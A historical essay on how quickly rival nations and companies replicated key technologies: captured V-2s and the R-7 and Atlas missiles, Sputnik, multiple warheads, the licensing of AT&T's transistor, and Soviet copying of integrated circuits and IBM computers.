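After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had captured German V-2 missiles and some of the engineers who had built them, whereas China had foreign jet engines to take apart but few of the people who knew how to make them. The United States got most of the senior German engineers, but the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile about 15 months before the United States did. The United States, however, put its missile into service first.

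The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, a rocket that burns its fuel early and then coasts to its target like an artillery shell. It first flew successfully in October 1942. It could carry a one-ton warhead about 300 kilometres, and neither guns nor fighters could stop it.

### Dividing the V-2

Wernher von Braun, who led the V-2's development, surrendered to the Americans with most of his senior staff. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports that on 20 June 1945 he and about 1,000 other engineers and relatives left eastern Germany for the American zone, ahead of the Soviet army. American troops also removed parts for about 100 missiles and some 14 tons of documents. When Soviet teams reached the underground V-2 factory, they found it mostly abandoned. The US Army later brought about 120 of the Germans to Texas.

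Soviet recruiters offered high pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany, but few of the leading specialists accepted. Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control, was one of the few. His staff drew up a new set of plans and restarted production of the missile in Germany.

Despite the promise to let the specialists stay, Stalin signed a secret decision in May 1946 to move all the work to the Soviet Union. Early on 22 October, soldiers woke the specialists at home and told them to pack. As many as 7,000 people, including relatives, went east. Only about 500 were rocket engineers and their families, and most of the rest worked on aircraft or nuclear technology.

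Counts of the rocket specialists vary. *Challenge to Apollo* says about 150 arrived in Moscow. *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, puts the first group at 50 but estimates that 350 to 400 German missile specialists were in the Soviet Union by 1948.

### From a copy to the R-7

Sergei Korolev, the Soviet chief designer, did not want to spend years copying the German V-2. In January 1947 he asked to start on a longer-range missile, the R-2, but the government insisted on a copy of the V-2 first, as it had with the American bomb. Korolev warned that copying the V-2 would take more than replacing German materials with Soviet ones.

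The Soviet Union first fired V-2s in October and November 1947, and only five of the 11 reached their targets. Assembly had taken far longer than Soviet leaders had hoped, according to War on the Rocks. The Soviet-built copy, the R-1, first flew successfully on 10 October 1948, six years after the V-2's first success and more than three years after Soviet troops took over the factory. Soviet engineers copied the Nene jet engine in half that time, but they already had an aircraft engine industry, whereas they had to create an industry for large rockets.

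| Missile | First successful flight | Range | Relation to the V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | 1948 | 270 km | Near copy |
| R-2 | 1950 | about 600 km | Longer, with a warhead that separates in flight |
| R-5 | 1953 | about 1,200 km | Last of the line, with a more powerful V-2 type of engine |
| R-7 | 1957 | about 8,000 km | New engines and layout |

Korolev's team also designed the R-3, a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, but abandoned it to go straight to an intercontinental missile. Stalin signed the order for one on 13 February 1953, according to Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*.

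The engineers at first planned a rocket of 170 to 200 tons that could carry a three-ton warhead. After the Layer Cake test of August 1953, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, Vyacheslav Malyshev, asked Andrei Sakharov for a short report on the next hydrogen bomb. Sakharov later recalled writing it on the spot, with nobody to consult. Malyshev used it to set the weight of the warhead. That October he told Korolev's designers that their missile had to lift six tons, or at least five.

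The R-7 grew to about 270 tons as a result. Its size came from a hasty guess about a bomb that Sakharov had described but the Soviet Union never built.

A rocket this heavy needed far more thrust, and the engine designer Valentin Glushko could not get large combustion chambers to burn steadily. Another designer, Aleksei Isayev, had shown that several small chambers could work together, so Glushko built an engine in which a single pump fed four of them. The R-7 had five of these engines, one in its core and one in each of the four boosters around it. Together they produced nearly 400 tons of thrust, about 16 times as much as the V-2's engine. All five started on the ground, which avoided the risk of lighting an engine at high altitude.

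The first R-7 caught fire on 15 May 1957 and broke up after 98 seconds. The second failed to leave the pad on three attempts in June, and the third broke up in July. On 21 August the fourth flew 6,500 kilometres to Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, where its dummy warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the ground.

### What the Germans contributed

*Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (1951), by the Soviet armaments minister, lists the Germans' work year by year. In 1947 they helped restore the V-2's documents, assemble ten missiles and carry out the flight tests. Two of them, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, helped find out why an early test missile had veered off course. Later the Germans built instruments and guidance simulators, which Soviet engineers used. But Ustinov reported that by October 1951 they were no longer giving substantial help, because they had been cut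 off from modern science and technology for so long.

The Soviet government itself caused that isolation. It gradually moved Gröttrup's team to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake between Moscow and Leningrad, where the Germans designed missiles but could not test them. In December 1948 Gröttrup told visiting officials that developing his first design further was pointless without experiments.

In April 1949 Ustinov asked the German team for a missile that could carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres. Korolev's R-3 had the same specifications, so Ustinov was probably looking for ideas that Soviet designers could use. The Germans proposed a cone-shaped rocket with a single 100-ton engine. The Soviet Union didn't build this missile or any of the others the Germans designed.

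In March 1950, almost three years before Stalin ordered an intercontinental missile, the ministry barred the Germans from classified material. In April it decided to end their work on long-range missiles, and most of them went home between December 1951 and November 1953.

Accounts still differ on how much the Germans contributed to Soviet missiles. The National Security Agency's history concludes that German help let the Soviet Union "leap years ahead". But it also acknowledges that the Germans knew of none of their missiles going into production, and that their isolation makes it hard to separate their work from Soviet work. Chertok, who belonged to Korolev's team, writes in *Rockets and People* that the team quickly outgrew German technology. The historian Olaf Przybilski sees German influence in the R-7's conical boosters, which resemble the shape Gröttrup's team had proposed.

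Przybilski may be right about the R-7's shape, but the hardest part of the rocket was its engines. The Germans had proposed one very large engine, whereas Glushko succeeded by combining many small combustion chambers. The R-7 also burned kerosene instead of alcohol, and steered with small extra engines rather than the V-2's exhaust vanes.

According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Soviet designers might have floundered for years without Germany's V-2, but they made little use of the Germans themselves after 1947. A 1960 CIA report judged that the Germans had saved the Soviet Union a great deal of time, but that it could eventually have built missiles without them. Neither source estimates the time saved in years.

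### The American path to Atlas

The United States started early and then stopped. In 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the aircraft company Convair to study long-range missiles, but cancelled the contract in 1947 to save money. Convair used the remaining funds to fly three small test rockets in 1948. The Air Force did not fund an intercontinental ballistic missile again until January 1951, when it gave Convair a small contract for what became Atlas.

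In those years most of the money went to bombers and to two long-range cruise missiles, Snark and Navaho. This was reasonable because the United States had good bombers and could fly them from bases close to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States, and its first long-range jet bomber, the M-4, did not have the range the Soviet air force wanted. A ballistic missile was therefore worth more to the Soviet Union than to the United States.

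The Soviet Union also spent heavily on alternatives to ballistic missiles. In 1947 Stalin was keen on a rocket-powered bomber based on a wartime German proposal, and in 1954 the government ordered two intercontinental cruise missiles alongside the R-7. Some of the American spending on Navaho also helped Atlas. Engineers at North American Aviation studied V-2 engines, then developed engines for Navaho that led to those of Atlas. But unlike the United States, the Soviet Union kept building larger ballistic missiles without a break from 1947.

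The weight of the warhead also mattered, but indirectly. American officials doubted that a missile big enough to carry the warheads of the early 1950s was practical, and they did not commit to building a long-range missile until they expected a much lighter hydrogen bomb. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a crash programme. The Soviet government went ahead with a missile for the heavy warhead it expected to have. A heavy warhead makes a missile harder to build, so the weight can't by itself explain why the Soviet missile flew first.

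Hydrogen bombs therefore changed the two designs in opposite directions at almost the same time.

| | Planned launch weight in 1953 | Launch weight after redesign |
|---|---|---|
| R-7 | 170 to 200 tons | about 270 tons |
| Atlas | about 200 tons | about 110 tons |

Convair received its first long-term contract for Atlas in the winter of 1954–55, about eight months after the Soviet decree on the R-7. Roughly half of the 15-month gap between the two missiles' full-range flights therefore existed before Convair started full development. The first two Atlas missiles failed in June and September 1957. The third made a successful short flight that December, four months after the R-7 reached Kamchatka.

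The United States had the best of the captured German experts but lost the race to build an intercontinental missile. That is not a fair test of what the Germans could do, because von Braun's group did not build Atlas. It worked for the Army, which wanted shorter-range missiles, while the Air Force controlled the intercontinental programme. The group's Redstone missile, which had about the same range as the V-2, first flew in August 1953, almost five years after the R-1.

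Both countries also had the V-2 itself. It gave each a head start, so it can't explain why one finished before the other.

### Sputnik and Explorer

The R-7 launched a satellite soon after it first flew successfully. After a second successful flight on 7 September 1957, it put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October. Soviet scientists had planned a much heavier satellite full of instruments, but it was not ready, so Korolev's bureau built a simple sphere with two radio transmitters instead.

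Some members of the launch commission had opposed using a missile to launch a satellite. Korolev got their agreement by proposing to let the Communist Party's leaders decide, since nobody wanted the blame if the Americans launched first. He then moved the launch two days earlier because he feared the US Army was about to launch a satellite on a Jupiter-C rocket.

Korolev was wrong about the date, but he was right that the Americans had a suitable rocket. Von Braun's group had developed the Jupiter-C from the Redstone, and in September 1956 one flew more than 5,000 kilometres with a dummy final stage. With a working final stage, it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik. But the US government had chosen a separate Navy project, Vanguard, to launch the first American satellite.

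After Sputnik, the government let the Army prepare a launch as well, giving final approval on 8 November 1957. Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on 6 December, and the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the approval. The four-month lag therefore measures how long the United States took to change its mind and prepare a rocket it already had. Developing the rocket first would have taken years.

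Sputnik weighed 83.6 kilograms and Explorer 1 about 14. The Soviet R-7 rocket could lift much more than the American one because its designers had built it to carry a five-ton warhead, so the Soviet lead in heavy satellites lasted longer than the four months between the two launches.

### The first people in space

Bostrom gives a lag of one month for human launch. Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, and the American Alan Shepard followed 23 days later, on 5 May. But Gagarin orbited the Earth, while Shepard made a 15-minute suborbital flight. The first American in orbit was John Glenn, on 20 February 1962.

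| Capability | Soviet Union | United States | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in space | 12 April 1961 | 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| A person in orbit | 12 April 1961 | 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

The second figure is the better measure of what the two countries could do, because reaching orbit takes far more speed than a brief flight into space. Shepard flew on a Redstone, a short-range missile, but Glenn needed an Atlas.

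The shorter lag could easily have been a Soviet one. After a chimpanzee's flight in January 1961 went higher and faster than planned, von Braun's team insisted on another test without a crew, which took place on 24 March. If Shepard had flown on that rocket, the first person in space would have been an American, although the Soviet Union would still have put a person in orbit ten months before the United States did.

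### The missile gap

Sputnik also convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 some officials forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred by about 1960 or 1961.

The gap turned out to favour the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that in 1961 US intelligence counted four Soviet intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about 40. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so Ellsberg's figure may cover only launchers whose location was certain. His figure was still closer to the truth, since RussianSpaceWeb lists only six launch pads for the R-7 family, including two at the test range.

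American forecasters had taken a successful test as a sign that large numbers of missiles would follow. But the R-7 was huge and used liquid oxygen, which is hard to store because it boils away. So Soviet leaders built a few and waited for better missiles, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production. The US Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates, but officials sidelined their views.

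The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the mistaken fear made the United States hurry, so intercontinental missiles arrived sooner. The argument is more convincing for the number of missiles than for the date of the first one, because President Eisenhower had already given the programme top priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik. The fear was understandable in 1957, when nobody in Washington could see how few missiles the Soviet Union was building. It became harder to defend once American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960.

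### Multiple warheads

The United States led the next major step, missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, by five years. Such a missile carries a small final stage that adjusts its course between releases, so each warhead falls towards a different target. The United States first tested these missiles in August 1968 and put them into service in 1970. The Soviet Union began its tests in 1973 and had the weapons in service by 1975. The lag was about the same for testing and deployment, unlike with the first intercontinental missiles.

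The technology required light warheads, accurate guidance and a small onboard computer. The United States was strong in all three, partly because its smaller rockets had forced designers to save weight. Soviet designers had relied on larger rockets with one powerful warhead, so they had less practice with compact equipment. It is hard to say how much of the five years came from these weaknesses and how much from a later decision to start.

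Once the Soviet Union had the technology, its large rockets became an advantage. Its heaviest missile could carry eight or ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. The Soviet Union's five-year lag therefore did not leave it with a lasting disadvantage in warheads per missile.

### Qian Xuesen

China's missile programme gained Qian Xuesen, a leading expert, because the United States drove him out. Qian was born in China and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 he questioned von Braun in Germany for the US military. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him leave in 1955 during talks over American prisoners in China.

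In 1956 the Chinese government put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. He could choose projects, train engineers and advise the country's leaders, whereas Gröttrup had spent his years in the Soviet Union designing rockets that nobody built. China had few people with experience comparable to Qian's, so he was probably worth far more to it than any one German was to Korolev.

Qian still lacked the factories and trained workers to build a large missile. The Soviet Union supplied drawings, advisers and R-2 missiles, which were an improved Soviet version of the V-2. China flew its own copy of the R-2, its first ballistic missile, in November 1960, a few months after the advisers had left.

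China launched its first satellite in April 1970, more than 12 years after Sputnik. It did not test an intercontinental missile over its full range until May 1980, almost 23 years after the R-7 and 25 years after Qian returned to China. Political turmoil and a weak industrial base explain some of the delay. Nobody knows how much longer China would have taken without Qian, but the lag was long even with an expert who had the government's full backing.

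## The transistor and its licensing

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, invented the transistor in 1947 and later taught other companies how to make it. Britain had given the magnetron to its allies and sold the Nene engine to the Soviet Union, but AT&T went further by offering standard licensing terms to almost any company that could pay.

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can amplify a signal or work as a switch. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, but they were bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out.

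### Two inventions, six months apart

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. They pressed two metal points, very close together, onto a piece of germanium. One point injected positive charges into the germanium, which increased the current through the other point. Bell Labs kept the device secret for six months while it prepared patents, then announced it on 30 June 1948.

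By then two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, had almost the same device. *How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan 2005) traces it to German radar research. Mataré worked on radar receivers during the war, and the work became more urgent after Germany captured a British radar set near Rotterdam. To reduce noise in a receiver, he put two metal points on one crystal, and he noticed that the voltage on one sometimes changed the current through the other. After the war he and Welker worked for a Westinghouse subsidiary in France. Mataré got consistent amplification in June 1948, once Welker had supplied purer germanium.

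The lag was therefore about six months. Riordan considers the two inventions independent, because nobody outside Bell's circle knew of the transistor before the announcement. The French company applied for its patent in August, after the American news, and Riordan calls the historical record sketchy, but Mataré's wartime experiments make independent discovery believable. Both groups relied on wartime advances in purifying germanium for radar, which helps explain why they succeeded so close together.

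In May 1949 the company was shipping the French device for use as an amplifier on the telephone line between Paris and Limoges. Riordan calls this limited production, while the Computer History Museum's *1948* says the company was making thousands by mid-1949. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, did not open its first commercial transistor line until 1 October 1951, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

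France did not keep up. Its government was more interested in nuclear power, and support for the Paris group declined. Bell Labs also understood the physics better, which helped William Shockley develop the junction transistor, which had none of the delicate metal points and was much easier to mass-produce. Welker left for Siemens in 1951, and Mataré founded the company Intermetall in Düsseldorf in 1952.

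### Why AT&T shared it

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T to separate it from Western Electric. It accused AT&T of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. Charging high prices for the transistor would have strengthened the government's case. According to PBS (1999), Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs, wanted to show that the lab shared its inventions willingly.

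According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, Jack Morton, who led the development of the transistor for production, argued that Bell Labs and AT&T would also benefit from advances made elsewhere. AT&T needed huge numbers of amplifiers and switches, so a cheaper and more reliable transistor would help it whoever designed it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) cites internal memos that describe this hope, but Bell staff wrote them about ten years later, when they knew the policy had worked.

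The armed forces wanted to keep the technology secret but also wanted several companies to be able to supply it, and these aims were hard to combine.

### What $25,000 bought

Bell Labs held its first transistor symposium in September 1951, for about 300 people. Only US citizens and people with military clearance could attend, according to EEJournal. Bell's staff explained the physics of transistors and how they behaved in circuits. The visitors left knowing what a transistor could do but had little idea how to build one, according to PBS. A Hughes Aircraft engineer who attended recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell kept its deepest manufacturing secrets for companies that took a licence.

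AT&T required licensees to pay a $25,000 advance on royalties (about $245,000 in 2021 dollars). Royalties were 5 percent of the selling price at first and 2 percent from 1953, so the advance covered $500,000 of sales at the original rate and $1.25 million at the lower one. AT&T charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on deafness.

In April 1952, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on manufacturing transistors and toured Western Electric's new transistor plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Accounts differ on how many companies already had a licence. PBS says 26 had signed up, the Computer History Museum says all 40 had paid, and Nagler and colleagues say more than 30 took a licence afterwards.

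One of the methods Bell revealed was zone refining, which it had kept secret for almost two years. The method purifies a bar of germanium with a heater that melts a narrow band of the bar and moves slowly from one end to the other. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid, so the molten band carries them along. If the solid takes up a tenth as much of an impurity as the liquid does, the starting end of the bar keeps a tenth of its impurity after one pass and a little over a hundredth after two.

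Companies also needed to know how to grow large single crystals, prepare their surfaces and attach the wires. A patent described the finished device but left out much of this. Bell published the symposium material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". Bell therefore shared a production method, whereas developers of open-weight AI models usually release the finished model without full details of how they made it.

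AT&T's Bell Labs did not teach outsiders how to manufacture transistors until 52 months after Bardeen and Brattain built the first one.

### Texas Instruments and Sony

Texas Instruments was a small Dallas company when it took one of the first licences. Around the end of 1952 it hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, where he had developed a way to pull large, pure crystals from molten germanium. In 1954 it became the first company to produce silicon transistors, which appealed to the armed forces because they work at higher temperatures than germanium ones. That October, 30 months after the symposium, a pocket radio with Texas Instruments transistors went on sale in the United States. Mataré's company had shown a transistor radio at a German fair more than a year earlier, but only as a demonstration.

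This success depended on both the licence and hiring Teal. Dozens of companies had a licence, but few had someone like Teal. Without a licence, Texas Instruments could not legally have sold what he made.

Tokyo Tsushin Kogyo, the company that became Sony, started later. Its co-founder Masaru Ibuka learned about the licences on a visit to the United States in 1952, and his partner Akio Morita concluded talks with Western Electric in 1953, according to EBSCO's *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology*. Nagler and colleagues say the company applied for the licence in 1953 and received it in 1954. The Computer History Museum lists Sony among the companies at the April 1952 symposium, but that does not fit these dates, so Sony probably had to learn from Bell's books instead.

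Sony sold its first transistor radio in August 1955, ten months after the American one. Its pocket radio of 1957 sold more than 1.5 million units. By then Sony was also inventing devices. *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) credits Sony with the first commercial tunnel diode, a very fast component, in 1957.

### The lead passes between companies

In a 1971 book, the economist John Tilton studied how semiconductor technology spread between countries. Lake uses the book to list which company first produced each major type of transistor commercially.

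| Type of transistor | First producer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Point-contact | Western Electric | 1951 |
| Grown junction | Western Electric | 1951 |
| Alloy junction | General Electric | 1952 |
| Surface barrier | Philco | 1954 |
| Silicon junction | Texas Instruments | 1954 |
| Diffused | Western Electric and Texas Instruments | 1956 |
| Planar | Fairchild | 1960 |
| Epitaxial | Western Electric | 1960 |

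Western Electric was first with both of the transistor types introduced in 1951. Other companies were first with four of the next six, and Texas Instruments shared a fifth with Western Electric. After about 1954, AT&T was behind in some types and ahead in others, so it makes little sense to ask how long rivals took to catch up with it. The United States kept its lead even though AT&T lost its own, because all the first producers in the table were American.

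British companies took longer. Britain's General Electric Company, which had developed the magnetron for production, attended the 1952 symposium. According to EEJournal, it was making point-contact transistors by 1953 and junction transistors by 1955. That puts it about two years behind Western Electric on the first type and up to four years behind on the second. It was taught the same Bell methods as its American competitors, so access to them was not enough for it to keep up.

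### Measuring the effect of the licences

Nagler and colleagues tried to measure how much the 1952 licensing encouraged other inventors. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so they counted citations to 72 patents by Bell's transistor researchers. They compared the counts with those for other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1952.

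Citations to the transistor patents and the comparison patents followed similar paths until 1952. After that, other companies cited the transistor patents about 135 percent more than would be expected from the comparison group. Citations did not jump again in 1956, when royalties fell to zero, so permission to use the patents seems to have mattered more than the price.

Citations from companies that had attended a symposium rose by about 600 percent, compared with about 100 percent for everyone else, which suggests that the teaching helped. But the attendees were probably the companies most interested in transistors anyway. They were also few, and two-thirds of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended. Attending was therefore not essential for follow-on invention, though these companies could still learn from Bell's books.

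It is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor. Interest in it might have surged around 1953 even without licences, because junction transistors had just become practical. To test this, Nagler and colleagues looked at IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T. These three companies' citations rose much less than those of other companies, which suggests that better technology was not the whole explanation. Nagler and colleagues still can't tell whether licensing led to more inventions or only made the same ones happen earlier. Only the timing matters for a replication lag, but citations don't show how many years licensing saved.

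### The 1956 consent decree

The government's lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, largely because the Defense Department argued that breaking up the company would harm national security. In return, AT&T had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all US patents in force.

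*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) studied the decree by a similar method, matching 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each AT&T patent an average of 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the 0.115 predicted by the comparison. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase.

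The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competing equipment maker could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which the decree excluded because they already shared patents with AT&T, did not cite AT&T's patents more.

The 17 percent figure is weak evidence about the transistor itself, because the main sample includes only patents published before 1949 and the two central transistor patents appeared in 1950 and 1951. In a separate test of transistor patents, Watzinger and colleagues found an increase of 52 percent, but they caution against taking it at face value. Nagler and colleagues later found 135 percent using a narrower set of patents, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which patents are included.

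The decree also seems to have had little effect on AT&T's own inventing, since its patenting grew only slightly more slowly than expected. But regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, which protected its research budget. A company without that protection might cut research much more if it were forced to give away its patents.

### Were rivals close anyway?

Capable rivals could make a transistor without AT&T's help. Mataré and Welker did so within six months. According to EEJournal, RCA began reproducing Bell's results in 1948, soon after the announcement. By November 1952 it was running a symposium to license its own transistor patents.

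Selling transistors took RCA longer. It launched its commercial line in May 1953, about five years after it started work, 19 months after Western Electric's line opened and 13 months after the Allentown visit. RCA had attended both symposia, so its history doesn't show how long it would have needed alone. But manufacturing transistors was clearly much harder than building a working one, and AT&T's teaching dealt mainly with manufacturing. That teaching may have saved large electronics companies a year or two at most, given that Western Electric didn't get its own line running until late 1951.

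The licences probably made a bigger difference to newcomers. American patents then lasted 17 years, so the two central ones ran until 1967 and 1968. AT&T could have used them to keep companies such as Texas Instruments and Sony out of the American market. RCA and General Electric could have relied on their existing agreements, but small companies had nothing comparable to trade. Patents, however, delay only rivals against whom a court can enforce them, so they would not have stopped a hostile government from making transistors for its own forces.

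## Integrated circuits and advanced chipmaking

Two German physicists in Paris matched the transistor within six months. The Soviet Union never caught up in integrated circuits, and China is still years behind in making the most advanced ones.

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one from germanium in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon devised a silicon version that was easier to manufacture. The first Soviet circuits followed quickly. Malashevich and Malashevich report in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that a plant in Riga began producing a germanium circuit by the engineer Yuri Osokin in 1962. That was about a year after American companies started selling theirs.

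Manufacturers build a chip in layers. For each layer, they coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, and remove or add material according to the pattern. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The number of transistors on a new chip has doubled roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, so followers have to match a technology that keeps improving.

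A copied atomic bomb is as destructive as the original even if it comes four years late. A copied chip has to compete with whatever the leader sells by then. If copying takes *T* years and the number of transistors doubles every two years, then:

- transistors on the copy / transistors on the leader's newest chip = 2^(−*T*/2)

A copy that takes four years has a quarter as many transistors as the leader's newest chip, and one that takes eight years has a sixteenth. The follower can close this gap only by copying faster or by starting to develop a chip before the leader has finished its own.

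### "Copy it"

In the early 1960s the Soviet engineer Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale. Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, ordered Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" within three months. This account is from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, as quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025).

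Soviet engineers could see the Texas Instruments circuit by taking off its cover and putting it under a microscope. Making it was much harder, because the process had more than 300 steps and a team of 250 people had to learn them from scratch. They spent 1962 to 1965 setting up pilot production, and a factory near Moscow did not begin making the chips in earnest until 1969, about eight years after Texas Instruments announced them. By 1970 other Soviet factories could make a much more useful type of circuit, but production of the old copies continued until 1991.

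That eight-year lag applies to one copied series. Malashevich and Malashevich say that another factory began releasing a silicon circuit in 1965.

Copying remained common. Soviet chipmaking tools measured in inches to make American chips easier to copy, according to an essay on the blog Free Market Alternative (2022). The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor appeared about four years after Intel's original 8080 and kept Intel's part number.

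### Two Americans in Leningrad

The American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant helped persuade Soviet leaders to invest in microelectronics. An article in the CIA's journal describes both as members of the spy ring run by Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. Sarant fled in August 1950, three weeks after the FBI questioned him. By early 1956 he and Barr were in the Soviet Union, where they ran a laboratory in Leningrad under the names Filipp Staros and Iozef Berg.

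*The American connection to Soviet microelectronics* (Kuchment, 1985) credits Staros with planning Zelenograd, the Soviet centre for microelectronics near Moscow. Kuchment relied on émigrés who had worked with Staros. Malashevich and Malashevich, one of whom worked for a Zelenograd chipmaker, instead credit Shokin and other Soviet officials. In their account, Shokin used the Leningrad laboratory for demonstrations. Nikita Khrushchev visited in May 1962, admired a small computer and a tiny radio, and approved the centre that August.

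The former director of one Zelenograd institute said that Staros's technical influence was "zero". This seems too harsh, because the director of another institute recalled that Staros had given that institute equipment for making thin films. Waiting for Zelenograd to build its own would have taken two or three years.

Neither American could have brought the secret of the integrated circuit, since both had disappeared eight years before Kilby built one. Staros kept up with the field by reading dozens of American journals. He had worked at Bell Labs and knew how to run a large research organisation. But he depended on Khrushchev's support and lost his post at Zelenograd around the time Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. When Staros died in 1979, none of his computers was in mass production.

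### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main family of large computers on IBM's System/360. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a CIA report that was secret at the time, called this low-risk. The decision saved much of the cost of designing computers and most of the cost of writing software, because the Soviet machines, called Ryad, could run IBM's programs.

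IBM had delivered its first System/360 in 1965, so the design was a few years old when the Soviet Union chose to copy it. Ryad models reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. The next Ryad family, based on IBM's System/370, was just as late. Soviet engineers had become more experienced by then, but IBM had also improved its computers.

Copying did not always bring the software with it. Two Soviet minicomputers followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's programs.

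### Smuggling the factory

The Soviet Union also acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, according to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The suppliers used false licences, dummy companies and misleading descriptions. In one year, the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 machines for growing crystals, 99 furnaces, 10 machines for aligning patterns and three circuit testers.

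The Defense Department said this equipment accounted for much of the fall in the West's lead, from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. The department wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage from smuggling. But smuggled machines probably helped more than sample chips, because a factory could use the machines without first working out how to build them.

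The Defense Department expected the gap to widen again because each newer chip would take longer to copy than the last. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more complicated processing.

### Three years behind, or twelve?

The CIA estimated the American lead in 1985 by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

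| Product | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Large general-purpose computers | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

These dates understate the Soviet lag because they don't reflect how many machines the Soviet Union made or how well they worked. When the CIA took quantity, quality and value for money into account, it added about four years to the lag for large computers, which makes it 11 to 12 years. Non-communist companies shipped 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made 100 to 1,000 times fewer.

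Malashevich and Malashevich give a much shorter lag of zero to three years for circuits developed at Zelenograd between 1964 and 1980. They say that Intel released a 4,000-bit memory chip in 1974 and Zelenograd released one in 1975, and that both released 64,000-bit chips in 1979. But the CIA thought the Soviet Union was probably producing only samples of the 64,000-bit chip in the early 1980s. Both accounts could be right if Zelenograd developed chips soon after Intel but Soviet factories took years to make them in quantity.

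Other estimates are longer. *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit* (2020) puts the overall Soviet lag in integrated circuits at about nine years and argues that it would have been much longer without copying.

The Soviet Union had unusual difficulty catching up in computing. A US intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West overall, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

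### Was copying to blame?

Copying explains why the Soviet Union could not get ahead, but poor manufacturing probably explains more of the lag. If copying had been the main problem, designs should have been as late as production, but they were often nearly on time, according to the account from Zelenograd.

Malashevich and Malashevich say the gap began to grow around 1980, and they blame a shortage of factories and the Western embargo. The Soviet Union had not built enough capacity for mass production, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to make chips in bulk, which left them little room to develop new processes. The embargo forced the country to make nearly all its own materials and equipment.

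The CIA put more weight on the Soviet system. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so they repeated it. Some design institutes produced machines that factories had to redesign.

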